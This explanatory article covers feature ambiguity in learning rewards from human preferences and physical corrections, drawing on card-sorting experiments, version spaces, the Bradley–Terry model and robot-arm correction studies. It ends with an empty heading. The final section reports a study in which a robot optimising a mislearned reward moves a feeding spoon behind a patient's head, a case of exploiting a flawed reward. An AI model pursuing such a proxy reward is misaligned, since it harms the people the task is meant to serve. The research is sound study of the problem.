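# Feature ambiguity in human preferences and corrections

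## Why one preference has many explanations

Preference learning teaches a machine what people want without anyone writing the goal down. A person picks the better of two outcomes, or steps in and changes what the machine is doing, and an algorithm searches for a rule that would explain those choices. Engineers use it when a good result is easy to recognise but hard to specify, as with how a robot should move around a kitchen or how a chatbot should word its answers. Feature ambiguity is a basic difficulty with this method. Two outcomes usually differ in several ways at once, and the person chooses between them as wholes, so quite different rules explain the choice equally well.

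A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk while its owner compares two possible motions. In the first, the cup stays far from an open laptop, stays upright and moves slowly. In the second, it passes over the keyboard, tilts and moves fast. She prefers the first. Perhaps she is worried about the laptop. Perhaps she only wants to keep coffee off the floor, and would have accepted a slow, upright cup directly above the keyboard. Fast-moving arms may make her nervous. She may also have two or all three of these reasons, and her choice would look the same in every case.

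An attribute is a property of an outcome that a person could care about, such as "far from the laptop". A feature is the learning algorithm's measure of that attribute, usually a number such as a distance in centimetres or an angle in degrees. The owner's judgement is a comparison. If she had grabbed the arm in mid-motion and steered it along the better path, that would have been a correction. Learning algorithms commonly treat a correction as a comparison too, with the changed motion preferred to the original. The algorithm uses many such judgements to fit a reward model, a function that scores any outcome, and the robot then picks motions with high scores. A confound is an attribute that varies together with the one she cares about, so that the data cannot separate them.

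Confounded attributes do no harm while they occur together. A reward model that scores only slowness will rank motions as the owner would, provided that slow motions also keep clear of the laptop. The model can fail after a distribution shift, when the outcomes it meets differ from those in the training data. On a new desk, for example, the slow route might cross the keyboard. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a reward model's dependence on such accidental correlations. It compares this to the video game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always to the right could end up running to the right instead of going for the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) observed that optimising a mistaken reward can itself cause a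 shift, because it drives behaviour away from the training examples and into regions where the predicted reward is high and the true reward is low.

### Counting the explanations

Suppose first that the owner has a private list of required attributes, and prefers a motion that meets the whole list to one that doesn't. This kind of requirement is called a conjunction. Suppose also that five attributes describe the motion: far from the laptop, upright, slow, low over the desk, and with the handle turned towards her. Each attribute is either on her list or off it, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible lists, including the empty one.

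The motion she preferred has all five attributes. The one she rejected lacks the first three and shares the last two. A list explains her choice if the rejected motion fails it, and that happens whenever the list includes at least one of the three missing attributes. Only the lists drawn entirely from the two shared attributes fail to explain the choice, and there are 2^2 = 4 of those. So 28 of the 32 lists survive. In general, if the preferred outcome has n attributes and the rejected one lacks d of them, the number of conjunctions that fit is

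2^n − 2^(n−d).

With five attributes, 16 lists remain possible if the two motions differ in one attribute, 24 if they differ in two, and 28 if they differ in three. If the rejected motion is worse in all five, 31 remain. The more ways the good motion is better than the bad one, the less we can learn from the choice about what made it good. This is inconvenient because people find such lopsided pairs easiest to judge.

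More pairs of the same kind do not help. If the robot showed her twenty more pairs, on other desks and with other cups, in which one motion is far, upright and slow and the other is none of these, all 28 lists would predict the same answer each time, and the count would stay at 28. Repetition does test whether a person answers consistently. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports repeated choices between two patients who differed in three to five features, and examined whether weighing many differences at once made the answers less stable. In its second study, stability was lower on average with five differences than with three or four, but it also varied a good deal between scenarios with the same number, and the number of differences explained little overall. The range from three to five is narrow, so this is weak evidence either way. If the result holds more widely, a person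 can answer a heavily confounded question the same way every time, so a steady answer does not show that anyone knows the reason for it.

A different pair does help, because either answer rules out a large share of the candidate lists. Suppose she compares the preferred motion with a copy that differs only in being fast. If she still prefers the slow one, slowness is on her list, and the 16 lists that include it remain. If she doesn't mind, slowness is off her list. That leaves the 16 lists without slowness, minus the 4 that never explained her first choice, so 12 remain.

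Varying two attributes at once is riskier. Suppose the copy is both fast and tilted. If she doesn't mind, neither attribute matters, so distance must explain her first choice, and only 4 lists remain. If she does mind, 24 remain, and she has to be asked again about one of the two. Testing one attribute at a time is more dependable. At most three tests settle the attributes that differed in the original pair, and two more settle the two that both motions shared, about which her first choice revealed nothing. No scheme of yes-or-no questions is guaranteed to find the right list in fewer than five, because four answers distinguish at most 16 cases and there are 28 possible lists.

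### Cards, arches and version spaces

The advice to change one thing at a time is older than preference learning. Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin studied this strategy in people in *A Study of Thinking* (1956). Lyle (1974) describes the set-up in detail in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*. The subject sees 81 cards, which vary in the colour, shape and number of their figures and in their number of borders, with three values for each. The experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "three green objects", and points out one card that satisfies it, called the focus card. The subject then picks other cards, and the experimenter says only whether each one satisfies the rule.

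As in the coffee cup example, a conjunctive rule fixes each of the four attributes at one of three values or leaves it free, which gives 4^4 − 1 = 255 rules. The focus card cuts these to 2^4 − 1 = 15, because a rule that the card satisfies can only require values that the card has. Bruner's group used the term "conservative focussing" for the strategy of picking a card that differs from the focus card in one attribute. That attribute belongs to the rule if the new card fails and is irrelevant if it passes, so about four picks are enough. "Focus gambling" changes two or more attributes at once, with the risk worked out above. A subject could also hold all 15 rules in mind and eliminate them card by card, but Lyle notes that people seldom manage it.

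He also proposed a strategy that the original work had apparently not explored, and found it in 16 of the 29 people in a pilot study. These people gathered cards that satisfied the rule and looked for what the cards had in common. This strategy is natural, but it is the most exposed to confounds. If the passing cards all happen to be both green and square, comparing them can't show which of the two the rule requires. A reward model that has to learn from whatever pairs somebody happened to collect has a similar problem, though Bruner's subjects could at least choose their next card.

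Patrick Winston built the same principle into a computer program in his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes the program's best-known lesson, in which a teacher uses four scenes of toy blocks to teach it what an arch is. The first scene is an arch, and the program stores a description of it as a network of objects and relations. In the second, the two uprights touch, the teacher says that this is not an arch, and the program marks contact between the uprights as forbidden. The third scene lacks the support relations and is also not an arch, so the program marks support as required. The fourth is an arch with a wedge in place of the top brick, so the program widens "brick" to "prism", the smallest class it knows that includes both.

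The second and third scenes are near misses, non-examples that differ from the concept in one important respect. With only one difference, the program doesn't have to work out which of several matters. A lecture on the program from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore describes the student as learning something definite from a single example, where other methods might need thousands of trials. But this depends heavily on the teacher. Minsky and Papert acknowledge that the wrong order of examples could send the program irreparably off track, and that it needs some prior ranking of differences, so that support and contact outrank colour. Whether two scenes differ in only one respect depends on how the program describes them, because moving a real block usually alters a shadow and some distances as well.

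When the teacher cannot supply clean near misses, the alternative is to keep every explanation that still fits. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) gave a procedure for this and applied it to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The procedure represents all the rules consistent with the examples so far, called the version space, and deletes rules as new examples contradict them, without going back over old examples. This is the exhaustive scanning that people find too taxing. A computer can manage it because the strictest and most permissive rules are enough to define the whole set. For the cup, the strictest surviving list requires all five attributes, and the most permissive lists require only far, only upright, or only slow. All 28 surviving lists fall within these limits.

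Two assumptions make it simple to track which rules remain. The first is the restriction to conjunctions, which the textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* treats as a bias. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 kinds of motion. If the owner could sort those 32 into acceptable and unacceptable in any way, there would be 2^32 candidate rules, and her first choice would still leave 2^30, or more than a billion. The second assumption is that nobody makes mistakes. If she preferred the slow motion on Monday but had no preference between the same pair on Tuesday, no candidate rule would fit both answers and the version space would be empty. *Generalizing Version Spaces* calls the demand for strict consistency with the data a fundamental limitation and relaxes it in part. Most work on human preferences instead treats the choices as probabilistic from the start.

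### Weights in place of lists

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. It assigns each outcome a reward and computes the probability that a person prefers A to B by applying the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to A's reward minus B's. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.88 when A's is higher by 2, and about 0.98 when it is higher by 4. The model can therefore account for an occasional odd answer as an unlikely choice, whereas the same answer would be a contradiction in a version space.

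In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of features. Write φ for the list of an outcome's feature values, w for the weights, and Δφ for the difference φ(A) − φ(B). Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·Δφ).

The weights enter this formula only through w·Δφ. If v·Δφ = 0 for every pair in the data, adding v to w leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore constrain w only along the directions in which the pairs differ. With five features and pairs that all differ along one direction, four dimensions of w remain free.

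Size and colour make the smallest example. Score large as 1 and small as 0, red as 1 and blue as 0, and suppose that every pair sets a large red object against a small blue one, so that Δφ is always (1, 1). A person who cares only about size might have the weights (2, 0), one who cares only about colour (0, 2), and one who cares equally about both (1, 1). All three prefer the large red object with the same probability. Now swap the colours, so that a large blue object meets a small red one and Δφ is (1, −1):

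| Weights (size, colour) | Chance of preferring large red to small blue | Chance of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A thousand more pairs of the first kind would establish very precisely that the two weights add up to 2, but would provide no more information about how that total is split between them.

A fitting procedure must still return an answer, and that answer depends on details unrelated to the person. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, moves w only along the observed feature differences, so if it starts from zero it ends at (1, 1), which gives both features equal weight. If colour is instead recorded on a scale three times as wide, Δφ becomes (1, 3) and the same procedure ends at (0.2, 0.6), with colour accounting for 1.8 of the total of 2. If the colours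 are then swapped, the model gives the large blue object a 17% chance of winning, compared with 50% on the original scale, although no human choice has changed.

Two features are rarely perfectly correlated outside constructed examples. If they are imperfectly correlated, data can in principle separate their effects, but this takes more observations. In ordinary linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of 0.95 multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about ten compared with uncorrelated predictors, so an analyst needs roughly ten times as many observations for the same precision.

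*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) applies the usual statistical remedy to choices made by large language models rather than people. The models chose between items such as names and numbers, and many features appeared in the winning item significantly more or less often than chance. But the features were strongly correlated, so a raw win rate could not show whether a feature contributed to the win or just accompanied something else that did. The paper therefore also fits all the features together, as multipliers on an item's odds of winning, and reports how much each one would raise the chance of winning above one half against an otherwise equivalent item. For example, a log-odds weight of 2 is reported as 0.38, and a weight of 0 as 0.

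The right quantity to estimate is how much a feature affects preferences between otherwise equivalent options. How far to trust the estimate depends on whether the data include pairs that come close to being otherwise equivalent, and on whether anyone measured the feature that really mattered. Minsky and Papert had a broader complaint about weights, aimed at the learning machines of their day. They wrote that the weight of each factor depends so much on which other factors are in the calculation that "each number itself has no separate meaning". This goes too far as a claim about every weighted model, since a weight has a definite meaning once the features vary independently, but it is still a good warning about correlated features.

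### Adding up, or all together

The lists in the cup example and the weights in the Bradley–Terry model also differ in how attributes combine. In an additive preference, each attribute contributes its own amount, and more of one makes up for less of another. In a conjunctive preference, the attributes count only together. If the cup example is reduced to two attributes, distance and uprightness, there are four kinds of motion. Each cell below gives the reward of one kind under four accounts of what the owner wants, in this order: distance alone, uprightness alone, their sum, and their conjunction.

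| | Upright | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the laptop | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Near the laptop | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Comparing "both" with "neither" sets the top left cell against the bottom right, and every account favours the same motion. The sum favours it by a wider margin, but because the scale of the weights is unknown, the margin can't show which account is right. The difference matters a lot for the robot's behaviour. If the owner's preference is conjunctive and the robot has learned a sum, the robot will treat an upright cup above the keyboard as half good, and may move extra slowly to make up the rest.

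The results of changing one attribute at a time depend on the starting point. Removing distance and uprightness separately from the good motion identifies a person who cares about only one of them, because she is indifferent to one of the two changes. But it can't distinguish a person who adds the two attributes up from one who requires both (a conjunction), since each would find either change worse. Subjects with Bruner's cards didn't have this problem, because the rules they were looking for were conjunctions by design. Adding each attribute separately to the bad motion does distinguish these two people, because only the one who adds the attributes up would see an improvement. However, it can't distinguish her from a person for whom either attribute is enough. Ruling out all of these explanations requires comparisons from both starting points, which is the reasoning behind factorial designs.

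The Bradley–Terry model can represent a conjunction if someone adds a feature for "far and upright", but adding such features enlarges the space to search. Five attributes have 31 non-empty combinations, each a possible feature with its own weight, and a "both over neither" pair still reveals only the total of the weights that separate its two motions. Without the extra features, the model fits a sum to a conjunctive preference as well as it can, and the output may not look wrong. Asking about attributes directly is one way to get more information from each judgement. For example, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks whether someone prefers spicy food to non-spicy food, instead of which of two mushrooms they would rather have.

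All of this assumes that the same attributes count in every comparison, which may not be true. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) modifies the Bradley–Terry model so that people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair, even though there is a single underlying ranking. Choices can then be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A. If people do choose this way, a one-attribute test is harder to interpret than the counting argument implies. When two motions differ only in speed, the owner may well notice speed and pick the slow one, even though she never considered speed when there was a laptop in the way.

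## A push that moves a robot arm away from a laptop

The owner in the coffee cup example can also correct the robot while it is moving, by pushing the arm away from the laptop. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling such contact, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she would have to push it again on every trip. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. The robot learns from the push and changes the rest of the motion.

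To do this, the robot first has to turn the push into a comparison. It starts with a planned trajectory, the one that scores best under its current weights. The push displaces the arm at one moment, and the algorithm spreads that displacement smoothly along the path, keeping the start and end points fixed. It takes the resulting trajectory to be the one she would have preferred. Finally it measures the features of both trajectories and shifts its weights by the difference:

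new w = w + α·Δφ, where Δφ = φ(pushed) − φ(planned).

The constant α sets the step size. The rule follows from assuming that people tend to push towards trajectories with a higher reward and that they avoid unnecessary effort. A gradient step on the Bradley–Terry model, with the pushed trajectory preferred to the planned one, moves the weights in the same direction, but by less when the model already predicts that preference.

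The owner controls only part of Δφ. She decides to move the cup away from the laptop, but the arm has several joints, and the way they are linked also affects the cup's height and angle. Suppose the robot scores three features from 0 to 1 and does not yet give any weight to the laptop, and that α is 1.

| | Distance from laptop | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
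| Pushed trajectory | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Difference, Δφ | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Weights before | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weights after | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The first weight is what she wanted. But the push also lifted and tilted the cup, so the robot now favours carrying it high and gives half as much weight to avoiding spills. On the next trip it might choose between two motions that both score 0.7 for distance from the laptop. The first is low and level, and scores 0.7 and 0.9 on the other two features. The second is higher and slightly tilted, and scores 0.3 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.46 and 0.48, so the robot picks the second, which is worse. Before the push, it would have picked the first. The robot can't detect the mistake from the push alone, because a person who wanted the cup higher and worried less about spills might have pushed the same way.

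Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their first user study could not reveal it because each task left only one weight to learn. Ten people corrected a seven-jointed arm, once when it learned from pushes and once when it used impedance control. When the arm learned, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 under impedance control, and they pushed less hard and for less time. The study is good evidence that pushes carry information, but it did not test whether a robot can tell which of several features a push was about.

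### One feature at a time

The proposed remedy is to assume that each push is meant to change one feature. To identify that feature, the robot can predict how its best trajectory would change if it raised the weights on the laptop, the table and uprightness one at a time, then choose the feature whose predicted change aligns best with the observed Δφ. This is too slow to compute while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so the robot can simply find the feature that changed most, in either direction, and update only its weight.

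In the example, distance from the laptop changed most, so the weights become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The low, level motion now scores 0.85 and the high, tilted one 0.73, so the robot makes the right choice.

The rule compares a change in distance with a change in angle, so the result depends on the scale of each feature, as it did with size and colour. Losey and colleagues normalise their features to have the same sensitivity, which is reasonable, but someone has to choose the normalisation. If uprightness had a scale three times as wide, it would have changed by −0.6, and the robot would have lowered the weight on uprightness and learned nothing about the laptop.

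In simulation, updating only one weight helped when the pushes were inaccurate. A simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The robot needed correction on an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person pushed exactly as intended, the two rules performed equally well.

Twelve people then did the same two tasks under each rule on the real arm, which carried a cup across a table. The features were path length, distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task the arm started with only the table weight wrong, and in the other with both the table and cup weights wrong. The researchers showed people the motion to teach and told them which features the robot tracked and which rule it was using.

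When both weights were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced final weights much closer to the right ones. Over the two tasks, it also produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported having to undo fewer mistakes. When only the table weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the cup weight, which was already correct, but learned the table weight less well than the other rule. The study found no significant difference between the rules in how long or how hard people pushed, and no overall difference in how far the arm's actual motions fell short of the ideal.

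Oddly, the one-at-a-time rule did less well on the task that seems to fit its assumption best. One likely reason is that a push meant to lower the cup sometimes tilts it more than it lowers it. The one-at-a-time rule then discards the intended lowering, whereas the all-at-once rule keeps both the lowering and the accidental tilt. Losey and colleagues suggest that the one-at-a-time rule is more useful when the teaching task is complex, and they leave open which rule is better for simple tasks. The evidence comes from twelve people and two tasks, and doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

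### Two reasons in one push

A person can also intend one push to correct two things. Suppose the owner wants the cup both farther from the laptop and closer to the table, and her push gives a Δφ of (0.5, 0.4, −0.1). The one-at-a-time rule learns about the laptop and ignores the table. If she notices, she can push again. The new plan already clears the laptop, so the second push should mostly change the height, and the robot can learn from it because the rule allows a different feature at each moment. If she doesn't notice, or believes she has already made her point, the robot never learns that she also wanted the cup closer to the table.

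Updating every weight would have captured both reasons at once, but also a small accidental change in the angle. So the choice between the rules depends on how often people intend the smaller changes in a push. The user study's second task comes closest to testing this, since both weights needed correcting. The one-at-a-time rule did better on it, but the participants knew which rule was in use and may have split their corrections to suit it.

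Sometimes a push has to make one thing worse to improve another. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) built a task around this problem in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong end of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct end squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that learns from each push separately infers from the first that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

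Their method scores the whole series of pushes. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the rewards of the trajectories after each push, counting earlier ones less, and subtracts a penalty for effort. It then compares this total with the best that any series of the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. Because of this comparison, the method doesn't count an unavoidable squeeze against a candidate that gives weight to the bag's shape.

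Nine people made five attempts each, and the robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of pushes and 31% when it treated them as independent, about the same as guessing. Using only the final trajectory gave 53%. In a simpler simulated task with one robot, the final trajectory did about as well as the sequence, because people could fix nearly everything before the end. The gain therefore comes from cases where no single trajectory shows everything the person wants. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the right weights were always among the three candidates.

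### When the robot lacks the feature

All of these methods go wrong if the reason for the push is not on the robot's list of features, because the robot then attributes the push to the features it does have. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for the robot to estimate whether any of its features explain a push before it learns from one.

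The estimate compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table. The owner twists the cup upright, and her hand happens to lower it by a few centimetres. If she had only wanted it lower, she could have pressed straight down with much less effort. The robot's confidence that a known feature explains the push is

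k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is her push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Four times as much wasted effort cuts the confidence to a quarter. When confidence is low, the robot changes its weights only slightly or not at all.

In a user study, twelve people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the relevant feature. Estimating confidence brought the arm's motion significantly closer to the desired one in those tasks and made no significant difference in the others. When the feature is missing, the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted, but it does less damage to the weights that were already right.

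A second experiment showed that this protection can fail. Twelve people guided the arm by hand through a whole motion, carrying coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. They were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from a person. When the arm started from one position, none of these features explained the motions, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. When it started from another, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From a motion of this kind, the algorithm inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

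Other people started from the same position and took a short route that ignored the laptop, and their motions gave low confidence. Confidence was also low with all twelve combined, with some lean towards the laptop. So the method can detect a missing feature only if nothing on the list varies along with it. Adding features to the list may not fix this, because a longer list has more features that could falsely explain a motion. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that only a lot more human input can solve it.

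Low confidence can also be misleading. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best motion by that measure drops straight to the table and stays there. Individual demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts at a feature the robot did have, though twelve together were enough to identify it.

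### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects that it lacks a feature, it can ask for one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the feature trace for this purpose. The owner places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The trace is a series of states in which the feature's value should only decrease.

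Each state on a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the robot experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs to compare. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Training also pushes the starting points of different traces towards one shared value and their end points towards another. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push it could not explain to set the weight.

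In a trace, the owner varies the feature on purpose, but other things change along with it. As the robot's hand leaves the laptop, it may also approach the edge of the table, and the elbow unfolds. The owner can address this by drawing the hand away in several directions and from several heights, so that distance from the laptop is the main thing the traces have in common. If the traces are too similar, they will share other changes as well, and the feature will remain ambiguous.

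In the experiments, the network's input included 27 numbers for the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, as well as the orientation of the hand. Bobu and colleagues found it "surprisingly difficult" to train on positions and orientations together because of spurious correlations between them, so they trained each feature on one or the other. This worked, but someone had to know in advance whether the feature concerned position or orientation and remove the irrelevant numbers.

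With that help, ten traces per feature were enough for most of the features tested, and the resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those of a network that learned from full demonstrations. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were far better than random ones and did not differ significantly from those taught by experts. But all twelve had technical backgrounds and, more importantly, the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues point out that they had not tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as someone might when she grabs the arm without thinking about why. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations, with the person teaching every feature separately before teaching the reward that combines them.

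### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Every method so far asks the person to move the robot, which changes many features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person change the scene. The robot replays the same path in a virtual or mixed-reality display, and the person drags the laptop away until the path is acceptable. The arm's path length, speed and posture stay the same, so the reason for the edit must involve the laptop.

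The edit works like a near miss, but it doesn't remove every confound. Dragging the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from a vase or closer to the owner. The edit identifies the laptop as the object that mattered, but it may not show whether the relevant feature was the laptop's distance from the arm, the vase or the owner.

The system, called FERRET, learns from traces made by moving either the robot or objects. It has two main designs. The relational model receives ready-made measurements for each object, such as its distance from the robot's hand, its type, and whether it is open, fragile or hot. The graph model receives the objects and their positions, and must learn which relations matter. It can also represent relations between two objects, such as an open cup beside a laptop.

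In the most relevant test, a cup stands next to the laptop, but the robot only needs to avoid the laptop. When the traces moved the robot, every model failed, including the original feature-trace method. Each learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had both stood at the start. The counting argument predicts this, because every trace that moved away from the laptop also moved away from the cup. When the traces moved the laptop and left the cup in place, the relational model learned something close to the correct feature. The graph models marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the original method did not connect the feature with the laptop.

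The relational model failed with one kind of correction and succeeded with the other, but the input also mattered. The relational model uses the hand's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop to the left is equivalent to moving the hand to the right. A clean comparison helped little when a model's input didn't include the relevant relation.

### Features that matter only sometimes

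Distance from a laptop may matter only when the cup is open, and distance from a stove only when the stove is hot. A push away from a hot stove can't show whether the owner wants the robot to avoid the stove or only to avoid heat. If the robot learns to avoid the stove, it will take pointless detours when the stove is cold. Neither update rule for pushes can by itself represent a preference that depends on whether the stove is hot, because each feature has one weight that applies in every situation.

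*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates how much a person values safety from how much a particular distance contributes to it. Its method learns a calibrated feature, which adjusts the ordinary feature's value according to the state of the scene. For example, every distance from a stove can receive the same value when the stove is off, while being close counts as much worse than being far away when it is on high. The reward can remain a weighted sum because the calibrated feature already includes the effect of heat.

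The robot learns these adjustments through a type of feature query in which it shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a named feature. When asked about distance from the laptop, a person might choose a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the keyboard. When asked about distance from the stove, they would rate two states as equal if the stove is off in both, however close the robot is. Answers of "equal" are especially informative because they identify the conditions under which a feature stops mattering.

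In tests with simulated people, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as competing methods to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten queries. These counts are for the final stage, in which the robot learns the weights. In tests where only one feature depended on context, each method had already received 100 queries in an earlier stage, and the researchers assumed that a person could identify that feature. In a study with twelve real participants, people could teach their own contextual preferences, which differed from person to person. The method avoids much of the ambiguity by naming the feature in the question, so it helps less if the person doesn't know which feature to name.

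Ngui and colleagues tested a preference of the same form: avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not when carrying a closed one. This is a true conjunction, because a motion is bad only if the cup is both open and near the laptop. They supplied traces in which the robot moved away from the laptop while carrying an open cup, and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. Together, the traces cover near and far positions with both kinds of cup, as in a factorial design. None of them involve editing the scene, so any success on this test is evidence for the contrasting traces and the models, not for the idea of moving objects.

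It is hard to tell from the paper how well the models did. The original feature-trace method has no information about lids, so it had to learn the same feature for both cups. Ngui and colleagues write that the three newer models learned "similar features for the open and closed conditions", yet the two versions of the graph model had close to zero error with the closed cup. The correct feature for a closed cup is zero everywhere, so a model that learned the same feature for both cups could get the closed cup right only by ignoring the laptop when the cup was open too. Ngui and colleagues conclude that graph models are better at capturing preferences that depend on an object's attributes, which suggests that these models did separate the two cases and that the quoted sentence is badly worded. But low error with the closed cup isn't enough to show this, because a model that never avoided anything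 would also have low error there.

All the traces in these tests came from the researchers, who knew which feature they were trying to teach. They repeated each test with five random seeds and specified attributes such as "open" by hand. They have not yet run a user study, though they plan one on how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. The choice matters because scene edits work only for preferences about objects. If the owner objects to the arm's speed but moves the laptop because it is the easiest thing to move, the robot will learn a preference about the laptop instead of one about speed.

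## A feeding robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head

A push or two gives a robot very little data. Tien and colleagues tested whether tens of thousands of comparisons would clear up the ambiguity. They describe their paper, released in 2022 and formally published in 2023, as the first systematic study of how confounds cause errors in reward models learned from preferences.

The researchers used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator has a formula for the true reward, which the researchers used in place of a human judge. They trained an expert robot on the true reward, then made it act at random for varying proportions of the time, from never to always. This gave 324 trajectories of widely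 varying quality. Comparing each with every other made 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs, and in each pair the trajectory with the higher true reward counted as preferred. A small neural network learned a reward from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, the researchers trained a new robot for a million steps to maximise the learned reward.

Bad behaviour at the end of this process could also have come from an overfitted network or a robot that had practised poorly, rather than from a wrong learned reward. The researchers therefore looked for three conditions together: the reward model predicted preferences well on trajectories it had not seen, the robot that optimised it behaved badly, and the learned reward was higher for this bad behaviour than for that of a robot trained on the true reward. All three tasks met these conditions. The researchers use the term "reward misidentification"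 for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a robot optimises it.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, robot trained on learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, robot trained on true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward for the first robot | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
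| Learned reward for the second robot | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

An extra task, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, shows why the last two rows matter. With the largest dataset, the robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the robot trained on the true reward. But the learned reward was much higher for the better robot, so the problem was in the other robot's training, not in the learned reward. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input, so the model had less room for confusion.

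### Two distances that agree in front of the mouth

In Feeding, the true reward includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The reward model received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as a set of signed numbers, one for each direction. Take only the front-to-back direction, with the mouth at zero, positions in front of it negative and positions behind it positive. Here is how two candidate rewards score five positions, in centimetres:

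| Position of spoon | −20 | −5 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the absolute distance | −20 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Signed distance | −20 | −5 | 0 | +10 | +20 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the mouth, so comparisons between positions there cannot distinguish them. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the data contained far more low-reward states in front of the mouth than behind it. The network learned something close to the signed distance. Its reward rose steadily as the spoon moved toward the back of the head and kept rising past the mouth, where it should have started to fall.

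When the new robot practised, it first learned to bring the spoon towards the face, as it should. It then found that moving the spoon further, towards and even behind the patient's head, earned a higher learned reward than feeding the patient. The learned reward also covered other things, such as spilling food, which it correctly scored as worse than feeding, and the robot still succeeded in 60% of its attempts. The success rate rose with more data, from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140. In Itch Scratching, however, it stayed below 2% at every dataset size.

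### Why the test score looked fine

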